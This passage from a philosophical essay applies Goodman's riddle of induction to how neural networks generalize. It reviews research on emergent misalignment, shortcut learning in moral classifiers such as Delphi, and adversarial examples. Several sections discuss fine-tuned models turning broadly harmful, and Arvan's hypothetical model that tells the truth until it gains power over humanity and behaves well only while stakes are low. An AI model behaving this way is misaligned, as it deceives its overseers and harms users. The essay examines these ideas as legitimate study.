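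Chemists also had to abandon old categories. For some two thousand years, educated people sorted matter into earth, air, fire and water. A defender of parity can say that a bad tradition doesn't discredit moral concepts, just as this one doesn't discredit chemistry. But chemists abandoned the four elements partly because experiments contradicted them, for instance when they separated water into two gases and then made water from those gases again. A network trained on old court records would go on projecting "unfaithful wife" successfully as long as the judges who marked its answers shared the classification.

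## What decides which predicate a network projects

A network trained on old court records projects "unfaithful wife" because of those records. The records also fit other predicates, such as "wife whose husband went to court", and a second network trained on them might project one of these instead. The entrenchment view implies that a network's history decides between such rivals, but the measured bias towards simple functions suggests that its architecture determines much of the choice before training starts. Experiments published in 2026 help to separate these influences and suggest that chance also matters.

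### Old distinctions under new names

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, taught language models new words for distinctions the models already had. They took a known relation, such as the one between a place and its continent, and replaced each possible answer with a random animal. Paris was paired with "crab" because it is in Europe, and Tokyo with "zebra" because it is in Asia. They then fine-tuned the model on some of the places. The training text presented the animals as emblems in an invented novel and never mentioned continents. They then asked the model for the emblem of a place they had left out, such as Munich.

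The fine-tuning examples fit many rules. One assigns the crab to every European place, and another assigns it only to the European places in the examples and the zebra to everything else. Every model learned its examples perfectly, so its answer for Munich depended on which rule it projected. Like the shopkeeper's "verdel", the crab label had no history of past projections, and the model could extend it correctly only by connecting it to an older distinction.

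Mehri and Schütze used *linear probes* to measure how accessible the older distinctions were. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes weighted sums of a network's internal activity. If a probe can correctly classify Paris as being in Europe from a model's representation of "Paris", the relation is *linearly readable*. They fitted the probes before fine-tuning and scored them on places left out of the fitting.

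Across 70 relations, readability strongly predicted how well the new labels carried over to the places left out, with a correlation between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of the 11 models, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for the number of answers, the number of training examples, how often the places and other subjects occur in text, and how well the model recalled the original facts. Recall was a weaker predictor. A model may complete "Paris is located in" correctly for every city and still fail to use that knowledge to extend the new labels. Mehri and Schütze call such facts *inert*.

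The choice of labels hardly mattered. In the smallest model, the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 when words from thirteen other categories replaced the animal names. This fits Goodman's view that entrenchment belongs to the class of things a word picks out, not to the word itself.

The models' mistakes also matched the probes' guesses more often than chance. A model that labels Munich "zebra", for example, has in effect placed it in Asia. The probe's three best guesses accounted for 21.5 per cent of the errors, against 8.8 per cent when the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers. The original model's guesses when asked directly accounted for 11.5 per cent, against 7.3 per cent after shuffling. Most errors therefore have some other source. The evidence is also correlational, since nobody made a relation more readable to see whether its new labels would then carry over.

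### Whether readability is entrenchment

For a network, entrenchment is how much past training relied on a distinction, whereas readability describes the network as it is now. Entrenchment may well produce readability, but the controls don't settle whether it does. The frequency control counts how often subjects such as Paris and Munich occur in a public collection of text that stands in for the models' own training data. But a city can appear in many hotel reviews where its continent makes no difference. Entrenchment concerns the predicate, so a test of it would have to count how often sorting places by continent helped a model predict the text.

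Goodman's definition suggests an explanation for inert facts, because merely applying a predicate to known cases doesn't entrench it. A model that memorised the continent of each city separately has applied "in Europe" thousands of times without ever projecting it. On this reading, recall measures past application, while readability measures something closer to past projection. This seems plausible to me, though the experiment was not designed to test it.

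Readability also looks like the kind of feature that, by Goodman's own argument against innate dispositions, would make the record of past use unnecessary. If two networks with different histories had equally readable relations and projected them equally well, their histories would matter only as causes of that readability. Quine's account fits this better, with pretraining taking the place of evolution. The network begins fine-tuning with a standard of similarity and extends a new label to whatever is similar by that standard.

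### The same data and design, with different luck

If history and architecture alone determined which predicates a network projects, two networks with the same design and the same data would project the same ones. Yang and Park (2026) tested this in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* with 278 small networks that differed only in their *random seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, which here were the starting weights and the order of the data.

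The networks learned about an artificial world of 5,175 cities from facts such as the distance between city 6400 and city 8995. These facts never included coordinates, so a network had to work out something like a map from the relations between the cities. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each joined a pair of cities. In every fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test mixed cities from the two groups.

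By the end of pretraining, all 278 networks had losses within 5 per cent of each other. Most also learned the new task, with a median accuracy of 0.89 on unseen questions of the familiar kind. On the mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 networks reached 0.30, and 216 scored no more than 0.205, about the highest score among networks without a joint map of the two groups. Most networks had therefore learned a rule that closely matched the angle on the kinds of case they had seen and departed from it elsewhere, much as grue departs from green.

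Pretraining loss was little help in finding the good networks. Of the 27 with the lowest loss, only two were among the best 15. The pretraining seed mattered more than chance differences in fine-tuning. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the networks fourteen times each, the pretraining seed accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation. In a larger sample of 43 networks, it accounted for about 74 per cent.

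They also tested whether the luck came from the starting weights or the order of the data by combining the starting weights of each of ten runs with the data orders of the others. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights would do with another data order, or how well its data order would do with other weights. The two best new combinations scored 0.36 and 0.35, higher than the runs they came from. Each combination was pretrained only once, so the individual scores are uncertain, but no particular starting weights or data order seems to explain the advantage on its own.

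### Changing what a network has learned

To go beyond correlation, Yang and Park ran a separate version of the experiment in which they supplied each city's true coordinates to the network's internal layers during both stages of training. Accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city had a consistent but wrong position, accuracy stayed at 0.17. The shuffled coordinates identified the cities just as consistently, so the improvement came from the correct geometry.

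They also copied a representation from one network to another. They continued pretraining two poor networks with a penalty for differences between their internal activity and that of one of the best networks, and kept the penalty on during fine-tuning. Accuracy rose to 0.28 and 0.27. When they instead trained the poor networks to imitate the good one's outputs, the networks behaved more like it but still scored about 0.07. Evidently a network can't pick up the ability to extend the new task by imitating a good network's answers on the pretraining data.

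Later evidence may, in Goodman's terms, fail to displace a predicate that a network already relies on. In a further experiment, Yang and Park pretrained some networks on data that never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere, and these networks formed two separate maps. After fine-tuning on statements that did relate the two groups, they averaged 0.11 on mixed questions, and none of 25 runs rose above the 0.205 threshold. Copying the representation of a network with a single map did raise the average score.

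These results come mostly from an artificial world and networks far smaller than commercial language models, but Yang and Park repeated the copying on Pythia, a family of public language models with ten training runs at each size. The task was to combine two learned facts, such as the city where an invented person lives and the country that city is in. Copying a strong run's representation into the weakest run of the smaller model raised accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40, while a control that kept the weak run close to its own earlier state reached 0.26. Copying from the early layers raised accuracy no more than the control did.

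Yang and Park found no property of a representation that reliably predicts how well a network will do. Copying brought the poor networks only to 0.28, far short of 0.90, so they gained only part of the benefit the right geometry can provide.

### Why "relative to an architecture" is too coarse

The 278 networks had the same architecture and the same data, but they projected different rules. So if no predicate is projectible for every possible learner, projectibility would have to be relative to a particular training run, rather than to an architecture in the way that Quine's standard of similarity is relative to a species.

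The predicate a network projects may even change within a single training run. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested *checkpoints*, copies of language models saved at successive moments in pretraining. One test gave a model three solved sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by the question 68 − 60. Both "give the correct answer" and "give the next number" fit the three examples, but the first leads to 8 and the second to 4. A model with 32 billion parameters answered correctly 81 per cent of the time after training on 2.17 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), never at 2.19 trillion, and about 82 per cent of the time at 2.21 trillion.

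Scores on ten ordinary datasets stayed steady throughout, so the swings did not reflect general unreliability. A single further training step hardly changed the behaviour, and averaging five checkpoints only reduced the swings. Wen and colleagues think that shallow and general solutions compete for space in the network, and that the most recent training data may determine which one the network uses. Larger models swing less on easy tasks but show the same pattern on harder ones. A checkpoint's results on one dataset usually did little to predict its results on another, so the model does not seem to switch between being generally shallow and generally deep.

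Making projectibility relative to a run, or to a moment in a run, implies that no network can project the wrong predicate, since whatever a network projects is projectible by its own standard. This is a serious problem, because the networks that scored 0.07 were wrong about the angles.

It is better to treat the architecture as setting the odds that a network will project a given predicate. The simplicity bias that Mingard and colleagues measured is an example, and Yang and Park's figures can be read the same way. On that reading, a network with their design and data has about a 5 per cent chance of extending the angle task well and a 78 per cent chance of not measurably extending it at all. These odds depend on the architecture and the data together, but the most likely outcome is failure, so we cannot define the projectible predicate as the one a network will most probably project.

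### Bad in one way or bad in general

A language model's training data can also fit rival predicates with moral content. A model fine-tuned on code with hidden security holes, or on harmful medical advice, may begin to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as one from someone who is tired of her husband. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. The medical examples fit both "give bad answers about medicine" and "give bad answers", and many models project the second. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), this happens across model families, even when fine-tuning adjusts only a rank-1 adapter, a small addition that shifts a layer's activity along a single direction. Researchers still disagree about why models project the broader predicate.

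Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared the two solutions in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. They found that a model can learn to give bad advice about medicine alone, but only if training also penalises changes to its answers on other subjects. The general solution was more efficient, since it reached a lower loss, and more stable, since disturbing the learned change harmed it less.

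The earlier calculation with one feature for green and another for grue suggests how this efficiency could come from pretraining. Suppose the feature of size 3 is general and can make any answer bad, while the feature of size 1 is narrow and affects only medical answers. Making medical answers fully bad would take a weight of 1/3 on the general feature alone or 1 on the narrow feature alone. By the same formula, gradient descent uses both, with weights of 0.3 and 0.1. A medical answer has a badness of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, and an answer about marriage, which only the general feature affects, has a badness of 0.9.

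Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules in search of alternative solutions but found no strong run that was better aligned on broad questions at a similar or lower training loss. They could also use the activity that questions produced in a model before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to the same questions would be afterwards. As with the relabelled continents, the model's earlier state strongly influenced where the new lesson would apply.

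"Bad" is plausibly the better entrenched predicate. The text that models learn from contains many characters who are dishonest or cruel in general, and few advisers who are malicious about medicine but kind otherwise. This entrenchment would reflect how people write, and would leave open whether bad acts have anything in common.

Entrenchment alone can't explain a result from Wen and colleagues, who found that the same fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints of a model more misaligned and others slightly safer. A predicate's record of past projection grows during training and can't disappear between neighbouring checkpoints. The reversals might happen because the network's way of representing badness changes from one checkpoint to the next.

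*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this speed turned out to depend on the lengths of the replies in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the content, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Part of what a model projects from such data may therefore be the length of the replies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also cites work in which the measured amount of misalignment shifted substantially when different judges scored identical answers. I think "bad" is better entrenched than the narrow rule, but its lead over that rule, and over cruder cues such as reply length, varies more than the word "entrenched" suggests.

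### Arvan's sceptical argument

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, published in Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a far more sceptical lesson from the riddle. He compares a model that has learned to tell people the truth with one that has learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and to lie afterwards. All the evidence from before that date fits both rules, and any number of others like them. He concludes that no test, and no study of a model's inner workings, can reliably show which rule it has learned. The date has since passed, but the same argument can be made with a later one.

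Arvan also holds that misaligned functions vastly outnumber the aligned ones that fit the same evidence, so misalignment is always far more probable. This inference assumes that all these functions are equally probable, an assumption that Sterkenburg and Grünwald criticised in the no-free-lunch theorems. The experiments on simplicity bias show that networks are more likely to learn some functions than others. There are also countless functions on which a pocket calculator works until next Tuesday and then fails, but their number is no reason to expect it to fail.

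However, the simplicity bias would count only slightly against his example, because a clause about gaining power adds little length to a rule as complicated as "tell people the truth". The calculator is trustworthy because we know of nothing in it that could respond to the date, but a language model can represent both dates and whether it is being tested.

The same problem arises with people. Someone who has handled money honestly for forty years fits both "honest" and "honest until she controls the company's accounts". Organisations still appoint treasurers, and they are usually right to. Arvan's remedy is to keep AI systems in line as we do each other, with police, armies and social practices that deter misconduct. But relying on deterrence means expecting what has worked so far to keep working. The past evidence fits "responds to threats of punishment" and "responds to threats of punishment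 until t" equally well. If we can't determine from finite evidence what a model has learned, we can't determine from it what will deter the model either.

Arvan could reply that we know much more about people than about AI systems. We have seen many people gain power, and we share a biology and an upbringing with them, whereas no AI system has ever had power over humanity. This is a good reason for caution, but it rests on a gap in the evidence, like having no emeralds examined in daylight, and not on there being infinitely many functions. Developers could narrow the gap by giving a system limited powers first, though a system that recognises the stakes may behave well only while they are low.

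Yang and Park's results support a more modest version of Arvan's worry. Their networks had nearly equal losses and mostly good scores on familiar questions, and neither measure showed which networks would fail on the mixed ones. Internal evidence was somewhat more useful. A linear probe applied before fine-tuning placed 7 of the 15 good networks in its top tenth, where a random tenth would contain one or two. It missed the other eight, so a developer who relied on it would often be wrong, but this finite evidence still improved the odds of picking a good network. Arvan can answer that the probe may be reliable only until t, but the same doubt applies to ordinary instruments such as thermometers.

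## Shortcuts in models that judge moral cases

Yang and Park could tell which of their networks had learned an incorrect rule, because anyone can calculate the angle between two lines on a map. But researchers who train a model to judge acts can compare it only with people's verdicts. A model that agrees with those verdicts may have learned the predicate "wrong", or an easier one that coincides with it in the labeled cases.

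Computer scientists call the second outcome *shortcut learning*. Robert Geirhos and colleagues examined it across several fields in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). According to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), when an easy feature is enough to classify the training examples correctly, a network tends to learn it instead of the features that make the object what it is. The network that recognised cows by their pastures is an example.

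A shortcut is a real-life counterpart of grue. "Cow" and "animal on grass" fit nearly the same training photographs, but "animal on grass", unlike "grue", is an ordinary predicate with a long history of use. It may also be easier to compute than "cow", so neither entrenchment nor a bias towards simple functions reliably excludes it. We can find cases where the two predicates disagree without waiting until t, for example by photographing a cow on a beach. Likewise, we can test a moral classifier by thinking of rivals to "wrong" and running the model on cases where they disagree with it.

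### A test set without the easy cases

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, introduced the ETHICS benchmark, which includes everyday scenarios that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. In one unacceptable scenario, somebody smothered a crying baby. A model that relies only on the word "smothered" will classify this scenario correctly, but it will also classify as unacceptable a scenario in which a father smothered his baby in kisses.

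To reduce the value of such cues, Hendrycks and colleagues built a second, harder test set by *adversarial filtration*:

1. Use 80 per cent of the candidate examples to train two small language models, and keep the other 20 per cent for testing.
2. Record each model's loss on every example in the smaller part.
3. Repeat with five different splits, so that every candidate has a loss from both models.
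4. Average the two losses and put the examples with the highest averages in the hard test.

Suppose violent verbs predict the label correctly in 900 of 1,000 candidate examples. A small model that relies on the verb gets the other 100 wrong, and those 100 have the highest losses. If the hard test consists of those 100, the verb is misleading in every example, and a larger model that relies on it scores zero. The reversed colours in the test of invariant training exposed a shortcut in the same way.

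*Ethic-BERT* (2025) says the hard test ensures that models use moral reasoning instead of statistical shortcuts, which is too strong. The filter can work only against cues that two small models picked up, and a larger model may find a subtler one. It will also tend to collect mislabelled examples, since a model that has learned the right rule has a high loss on them. But if most labellers make the same mistake, the small models learn it, so the examples that contain it look easy and tend to be left out.

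### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model with 11 billion parameters trained to predict moral judgements. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the preprint that introduced it, describes the training data as 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, which earlier projects, including ETHICS, had collected from paid online workers. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that Delphi matched the workers' labels on 92.8 per cent of examples it had not seen. General-purpose models, including GPT-4, scored between 60.2 and 79.5 per cent without worked examples.

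The unseen examples came from the same sources as the training data, so a shortcut that worked in training would also work on them. Delphi also reached 86.9 per cent accuracy after training on a thousandth of the examples (at most about 1,700). It may have learned most of the relevant distinctions in pretraining, like the models that Mehri and Schütze relabelled, or crude cues may be enough for most of the test, and the accuracy figure is compatible with both.

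A better test used 259 situations that Jiang and colleagues wrote by adding context to simple acts. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. When people's verdicts shifted with the added context, Delphi's always shifted in the same direction, although its agreement with them fell to 74.5 per cent when the size of the shift also counted. Still, the three verdicts on bears fit both the rule that saving a life can justify killing an animal and the rule that words like "save" improve the rating of whatever they accompany.

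The public soon supplied more cases. Delphi got "Mass genocide for greater good" wrong, as the second rule would predict. Nautilus reported that Delphi called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". According to the Carnegie Council, it judged that spending $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children was okay, and that only $15 billion was wasteful. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the developers as admitting that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts and saying that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. These examples show that the 92.8 per cent came from a narrower range of cases than people ask about, but they don't show how often Delphi failed, because people who set out to embarrass a system will find its worst answers.

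Jiang and colleagues measured Delphi's errors on 8,094 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of them. Extra training on corrected answers to users' queries lowered this to 0.7 per cent. Adding "should" before "have" lowered the original model's figure to 0.2 per cent, which Jiang and colleagues took as a sign that it had learned people's aspirations. But the sentence with "should" makes a different claim, since a right that people ought to have may be one that their government denies them. A verdict that changes with the wording is therefore evidence of a shortcut only if the meaning stayed the same.

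### What the labels taught

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that many of the judgements behind Delphi aren't moral ones. Drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was judged "bad", though it is unhealthy rather than unethical. The answer was "you shouldn't" both for a pregnant woman who drinks coffee and for a Mormon who does, though the first case concerns health and the second a religious rule.

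Jiang and colleagues reply that they deliberately included many kinds of judgement, because recent work in moral psychology finds no coherent distinction between moral norms and social conventions. That may justify treating rudeness together with theft, but an allergy is neither a convention nor a moral matter. The reply does change what counts as a mistake. If the labels mark anything that is bad by some standard, a model that projects "bad by some standard" has learned the labels correctly, and the shortcut, if it is one, lies in calling the result a model of morality.

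Talat and colleagues also argue that even a perfect model of this sort would only reproduce the results of polling the same workers at the time. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) had made the same point within weeks of Delphi's release. Jiang and colleagues largely accept it. They say that Delphi predicts what people, mostly educated white Americans, think, and that it is unfit to be an authority on how to live. Talat and colleagues answer that any system that gives verdicts is prescribing, whatever its makers call it. Whichever side is right about how people should use Delphi, no test that the same workers mark can show whether it projects "wrong" or "wrong according to these workers".

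Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tried to identify the predicate Delphi had learned by giving it questionnaires that psychologists use on people. Delphi's answers put personal autonomy above religious and community values, and care and fairness above loyalty, as Fraser and colleagues had expected from labels by young, English-speaking North Americans. Delphi agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare matters equally and with none that allowed harm for a greater good. The coherence of these answers is some evidence that Delphi had learned more than a list of alarming words.

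On one questionnaire, Delphi agreed with every statement and every rephrasing and disagreed with nearly every direct negation. Its answers therefore didn't distinguish between the values until Fraser and colleagues added milder denials with words like "rarely". Delphi's handling of "not" is evidence against simple word-matching. But Delphi almost always accepted "Sometimes I am proud of my country", which a person would normally take to imply "but not always".

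Fraser and colleagues point out that some tests cannot distinguish between rival principles. Delphi's developers had shown that it rates running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. Someone who counts only consequences would agree, and so would someone who thinks both acts are forbidden but the second is worse.

### Changing the meaning and keeping the words

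Large language models have since replaced systems like Delphi, and they can agree with people even more closely. An earlier study had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's and people's ratings of 464 moral scenarios. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the models were responding to familiar strings of words. They changed 30 of the scenarios as little as possible, sometimes by one letter, to give each a quite different meaning. 374 Americans rated either the originals or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

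| Change to the scenario | People, before | People, after | GPT-4o-mini, before | GPT-4o-mini, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* him → to *shave* him | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly *neighbour* → *mosquito* | −2.36 | 1.22 | −3.47 | −3.28 |
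| Setting traps to kill stray *cats* → *rats* | −2.78 | 1.24 | −3.96 | −1.59 |

On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more. On the altered ones, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. The average rating moved by 2.20 points for people but by only 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 1.18 for Llama-3.1 70B. The average moved by 1.25 for Centaur, a version of Llama fine-tuned on about ten million responses from psychology experiments, so training on human answers hardly helped.

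This is the clearest case of a moral shortcut in these studies. "Wrong" and "worded like something wrong" agreed almost perfectly on the original scenarios, and the smaller GPT models projected something close to the second. But the altered scenarios are odd, and people disagreed about them more than about the originals. Readers might ordinarily take "shave him" for a misprint, although the instructions told both people and models that strange wording was not an error. There were also only thirty scenarios. After correction for multiple tests, the correlation between ratings before and after the change did not differ significantly between people and either Llama or Centaur. In a separate analysis, however, both models responded to the changes differently than people did.

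### Changing the words and keeping the meaning

A model that had learned the predicate "wrong" should also give the same verdict when only the telling of a story changes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four models in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were to blame. Another model edited the posts in several ways. The tested models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) judged whether the narrator, the other person, both or nobody was at fault, or whether there was too little information. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and agreed that the conflict was unchanged in all of them.

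Trivial edits, such as changing the location or adding an irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5 per cent of the verdicts. This is about what chance would produce, since the models gave a different verdict in 4 to 13 per cent of cases when they judged the same post again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 per cent. The order and placement of the instructions mattered even more. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared structured prompts that differed only in these respects, the verdicts agreed 67.6 per cent of the time.

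Some of these changes in verdict may be reasonable. In one edit, the narrator confessed to having reacted this way before, which a person would also take as evidence about who was to blame. A change in point of view can affect how much we trust the account. The verdicts were least stable in ambiguous cases, especially where nobody was at fault, and switching between "nobody" and "the other person" is a smaller error than blaming a victim. The study did not test human readers on the edited posts, so it can't show how much steadier their verdicts would be.

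*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a survey of 20 people in which relational, emotional and consequence-based variations of a case all shifted their judgements, the relational ones most and the consequence-based ones least. Language models seemed to give more weight than people to explicit practical justifications and less to emotional cues. A model's sensitivity to context is therefore not a defect if the model responds to the same things that people, on reflection, think relevant.

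### Looking for moral components

Tests like these examine only a model's answers. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked for the parts of the model that produce those answers. Given the words "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a language model may favour "justified" or "wrong" as the next word. An internal part that influences this choice could be responding to the moral content, to the fact that someone's conduct is being judged by some norm, whether moral or not, or merely to the word "morally".

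They separated these possibilities with 227 pairs of short phrases. The two phrases in a pair differ by a word or so, and one describes something better than the other:

| Kind of pair | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | comforting / mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | 37 | inspecting / forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | greeting / avoiding the host at a party |
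| Taste | 24 | trimming / hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| Descriptive | 40 | the harvest after steady rain / severe drought |

Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs. Liga and colleagues kept only the pairs for which at least four annotators chose the intended better phrase and recognised the intended kind of standard. The annotators also rated how moral the difference within each pair was on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other norms. Fourteen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters then completed each phrase in two forms, one ending in "is morally" and the other in "is".

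The main experiment concerned *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Liga and colleagues measured the influence of each head as follows:

1. Run the model on the worse phrase. Its score is the probability it gives to 14 positive words such as "acceptable", minus the probability it gives to 14 negative ones such as "wrong".
2. Run it on the better phrase and save the output of one head.
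3. Run the worse phrase again with the saved output in place of that head's own. The change in the score is the head's effect.
4. Do this for every head, and divide each effect by the sum of them all.

The division in the last step matters because the raw effects are misleading. In the smallest Llama model, 442 of 512 heads had a significantly larger raw effect on moral pairs than on neutral ones, because nearly everything in the network reacted more strongly to the moral prompts. A larger raw effect therefore doesn't show that a head is specialized for moral judgment. Shares show which heads contribute most on a given pair.

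In earlier tests on 73 other moral pairs, Liga and colleagues had picked the ten heads in each model that seemed most specific to morality. On the new pairs, these heads' share of the total effect was no larger for moral norms than for other norms. The ratio of the moral share to the non-moral share was 1.00 (97.5 per cent interval 0.92 to 1.07) with "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) without it. With "morally" in the prompt, disabling the ten heads removed 23 per cent of the models' preference for the better phrase in moral pairs and 28 per cent in pairs about other norms. It also removed 37 to 39 per cent of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios from ETHICS, while disabling ten random heads removed 1 to 3 per cent.

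The heads also contribute when no norm is involved. On 58 further pairs in which something good or bad just happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle, their share was the same as on pairs about conduct when the prompt lacked "morally". Their share was smaller on phrases about things, such as harvests. The common element may be how well things go for people, though the evidence doesn't establish that.

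### Features that followed a word

Liga and colleagues also tested *features*, the patterns that a sparse autoencoder learns and adds together, a few at a time, to approximate a network's internal activity. They had searched 14 large lists of these features for any that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. The moral prompts all ended in "is morally", while the neutral ones ended in phrases such as "is typically". "Has moral content" and "ends in 'morally'" therefore fitted the search data equally well.

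The new pairs showed that the features responded mainly to the word "morally", a shortcut that had passed for moral content. When descriptive phrases ended in "morally", the features were 70 to 99 per cent as active as on moral phrases. On moral phrases without the word, their activity fell to between 1 and 33 per cent of its earlier level. For example, a phrase about a harvest that ended in "is morally" activated them, while a phrase about mocking a child that ended in "is" mostly didn't. Anyone who had labelled these "moral features" on the first evidence would have projected the wrong predicate onto the network. The listed features also captured little of the difference between the two phrases in a pair, so the failure to find moral features among them doesn't show that the networks have none.

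The models do represent which standard applies. Given five example sentences and then a phrase followed by "is a matter of", every model gave the annotators' standard the highest probability of the five standards for 81 to 92 per cent of the prompts; guessing would do so for 20 per cent. In eight models, Liga and colleagues could read this information from the network even when the prompt didn't ask for it. Removing it weakened the moral verdicts by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight and weakened other verdicts less or not at all. The models therefore represent which matters are moral, but their verdicts depend only slightly on that information.

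### "Morally wrong" or "bad by some standard"

One interpretation, which the scores partly support, is that these models project "bad by some standard" and attach the word "morally" when a prompt calls for it. On pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence, the typical gap between the scores of the better and worse phrases was 0.68 when the prompt ended in "is" and 0.69 when it ended in "is morally". People had rated these differences as hardly moral, yet asking for a moral verdict didn't weaken the models' preferences. The gap on moral pairs did grow, from 0.71 to 1.00, so the word had some effect. However, the annotators rated the phrases and did not complete the sentences, and a person who had to finish "Forgetting the tent before the first camping trip is morally" might also write "wrong" because no better word came to mind.

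The other interpretation is that moral judgement works this way in people too. Jonathan Haidt, and separately Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, treat moral judgement as one use of a broader capacity for evaluation. If they are right, shared heads in a language model are not a sign of a defect. Elliot Turiel argued instead that children treat moral offences as a separate domain, more serious than breaches of convention and wrong even if an authority permits them. Liga and colleagues take no side, because they studied models, not people.

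Shared machinery is in any case poor evidence about which predicate a model projects. A calculator adds up restaurant bills and tax bills with the same circuits, and the two totals still mean different things. The way to find out is to run the model on cases where the candidate predicates disagree:

| Test | Surface cue | "Bad by some standard" | "Morally wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a word so that a wrong act becomes harmless | Verdict stays | Verdict changes | Verdict changes |
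| Retell the same act in other words | Verdict may change | Verdict stays | Verdict stays |
| Ask whether a merely careless or tasteless act is *morally* wrong | Depends on the words | Yes | No |

The first two tests separate a shortcut from a genuine concept. A model that follows the meaning in both and then condemns the uninspected tent as immoral has learned a broader concept than the one we asked about. That concept is legitimate for some purposes, and many of Delphi's labels expressed it. Its errors are also predictable, so we can correct for them, whereas we discover a surface cue only when some rewording happens to expose it. A further test, from Turiel's work, would separate "wrong" from "against the rules" by adding that the local authority allows the act. The model should then still judge it wrong to hit a child, but not to eat with one's fingers.

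Schröder and colleagues ran the first test, van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the second, and Liga and colleagues ran something close to the third. Each group used different models, so nobody has yet shown one model passing or failing all three. Most of these models are small or date from 2025 or earlier.

The most direct evidence that models project a distinctly moral predicate comes from 23 sets of phrases that Liga and colleagues call twins, which describe the same lapse with different victims, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or without fastening your own. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the models preferred the better phrase more strongly when other people bore the risk, and in none did they prefer it less strongly. Projecting "bad by some standard" would not explain this difference, but projecting "more harmful" might, if the models treat a child's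 injury as worse than an adult's.

The twins also show how much the third test depends on an agreed boundary. Liga and colleagues count neglect of one's own safety as imprudent and neglect of a child's as immoral, and most people would probably sort them that way. But Kant thought we have moral duties to ourselves. Someone who agrees would say that leaving your own seatbelt undone is morally wrong too, and would not mark a model down for classifying it that way.

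## What it shows when different networks learn the same feature

The tests with seatbelts and unpacked tents all depend on people to mark the answers. We can also check a feature without a marker by training a second network and seeing whether it learns the same feature, just as a second thermometer can confirm the reading of a first. If networks of several designs learn the feature, a fault in one design probably doesn't explain it. The feature might then be a real property of the things classified, rather than an *artefact*, something the method of processing produced.

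### Image features that people cannot see

Researchers have studied this question most closely with photographs. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, reproduces a famous case in which pixel changes too small to see made a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Many researchers at first took such altered inputs, called *adversarial examples*, as a sign that networks had fitted random noise in their training data.

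Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the alterations work by changing patterns that really do predict the label. They call a feature *useful* if it correlates with the correct label, and a useful feature *non-robust* if a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the image can destroy or reverse the correlation. Their main experiment looked for such features as follows:

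1. Train a network on a standard collection of labelled photographs.
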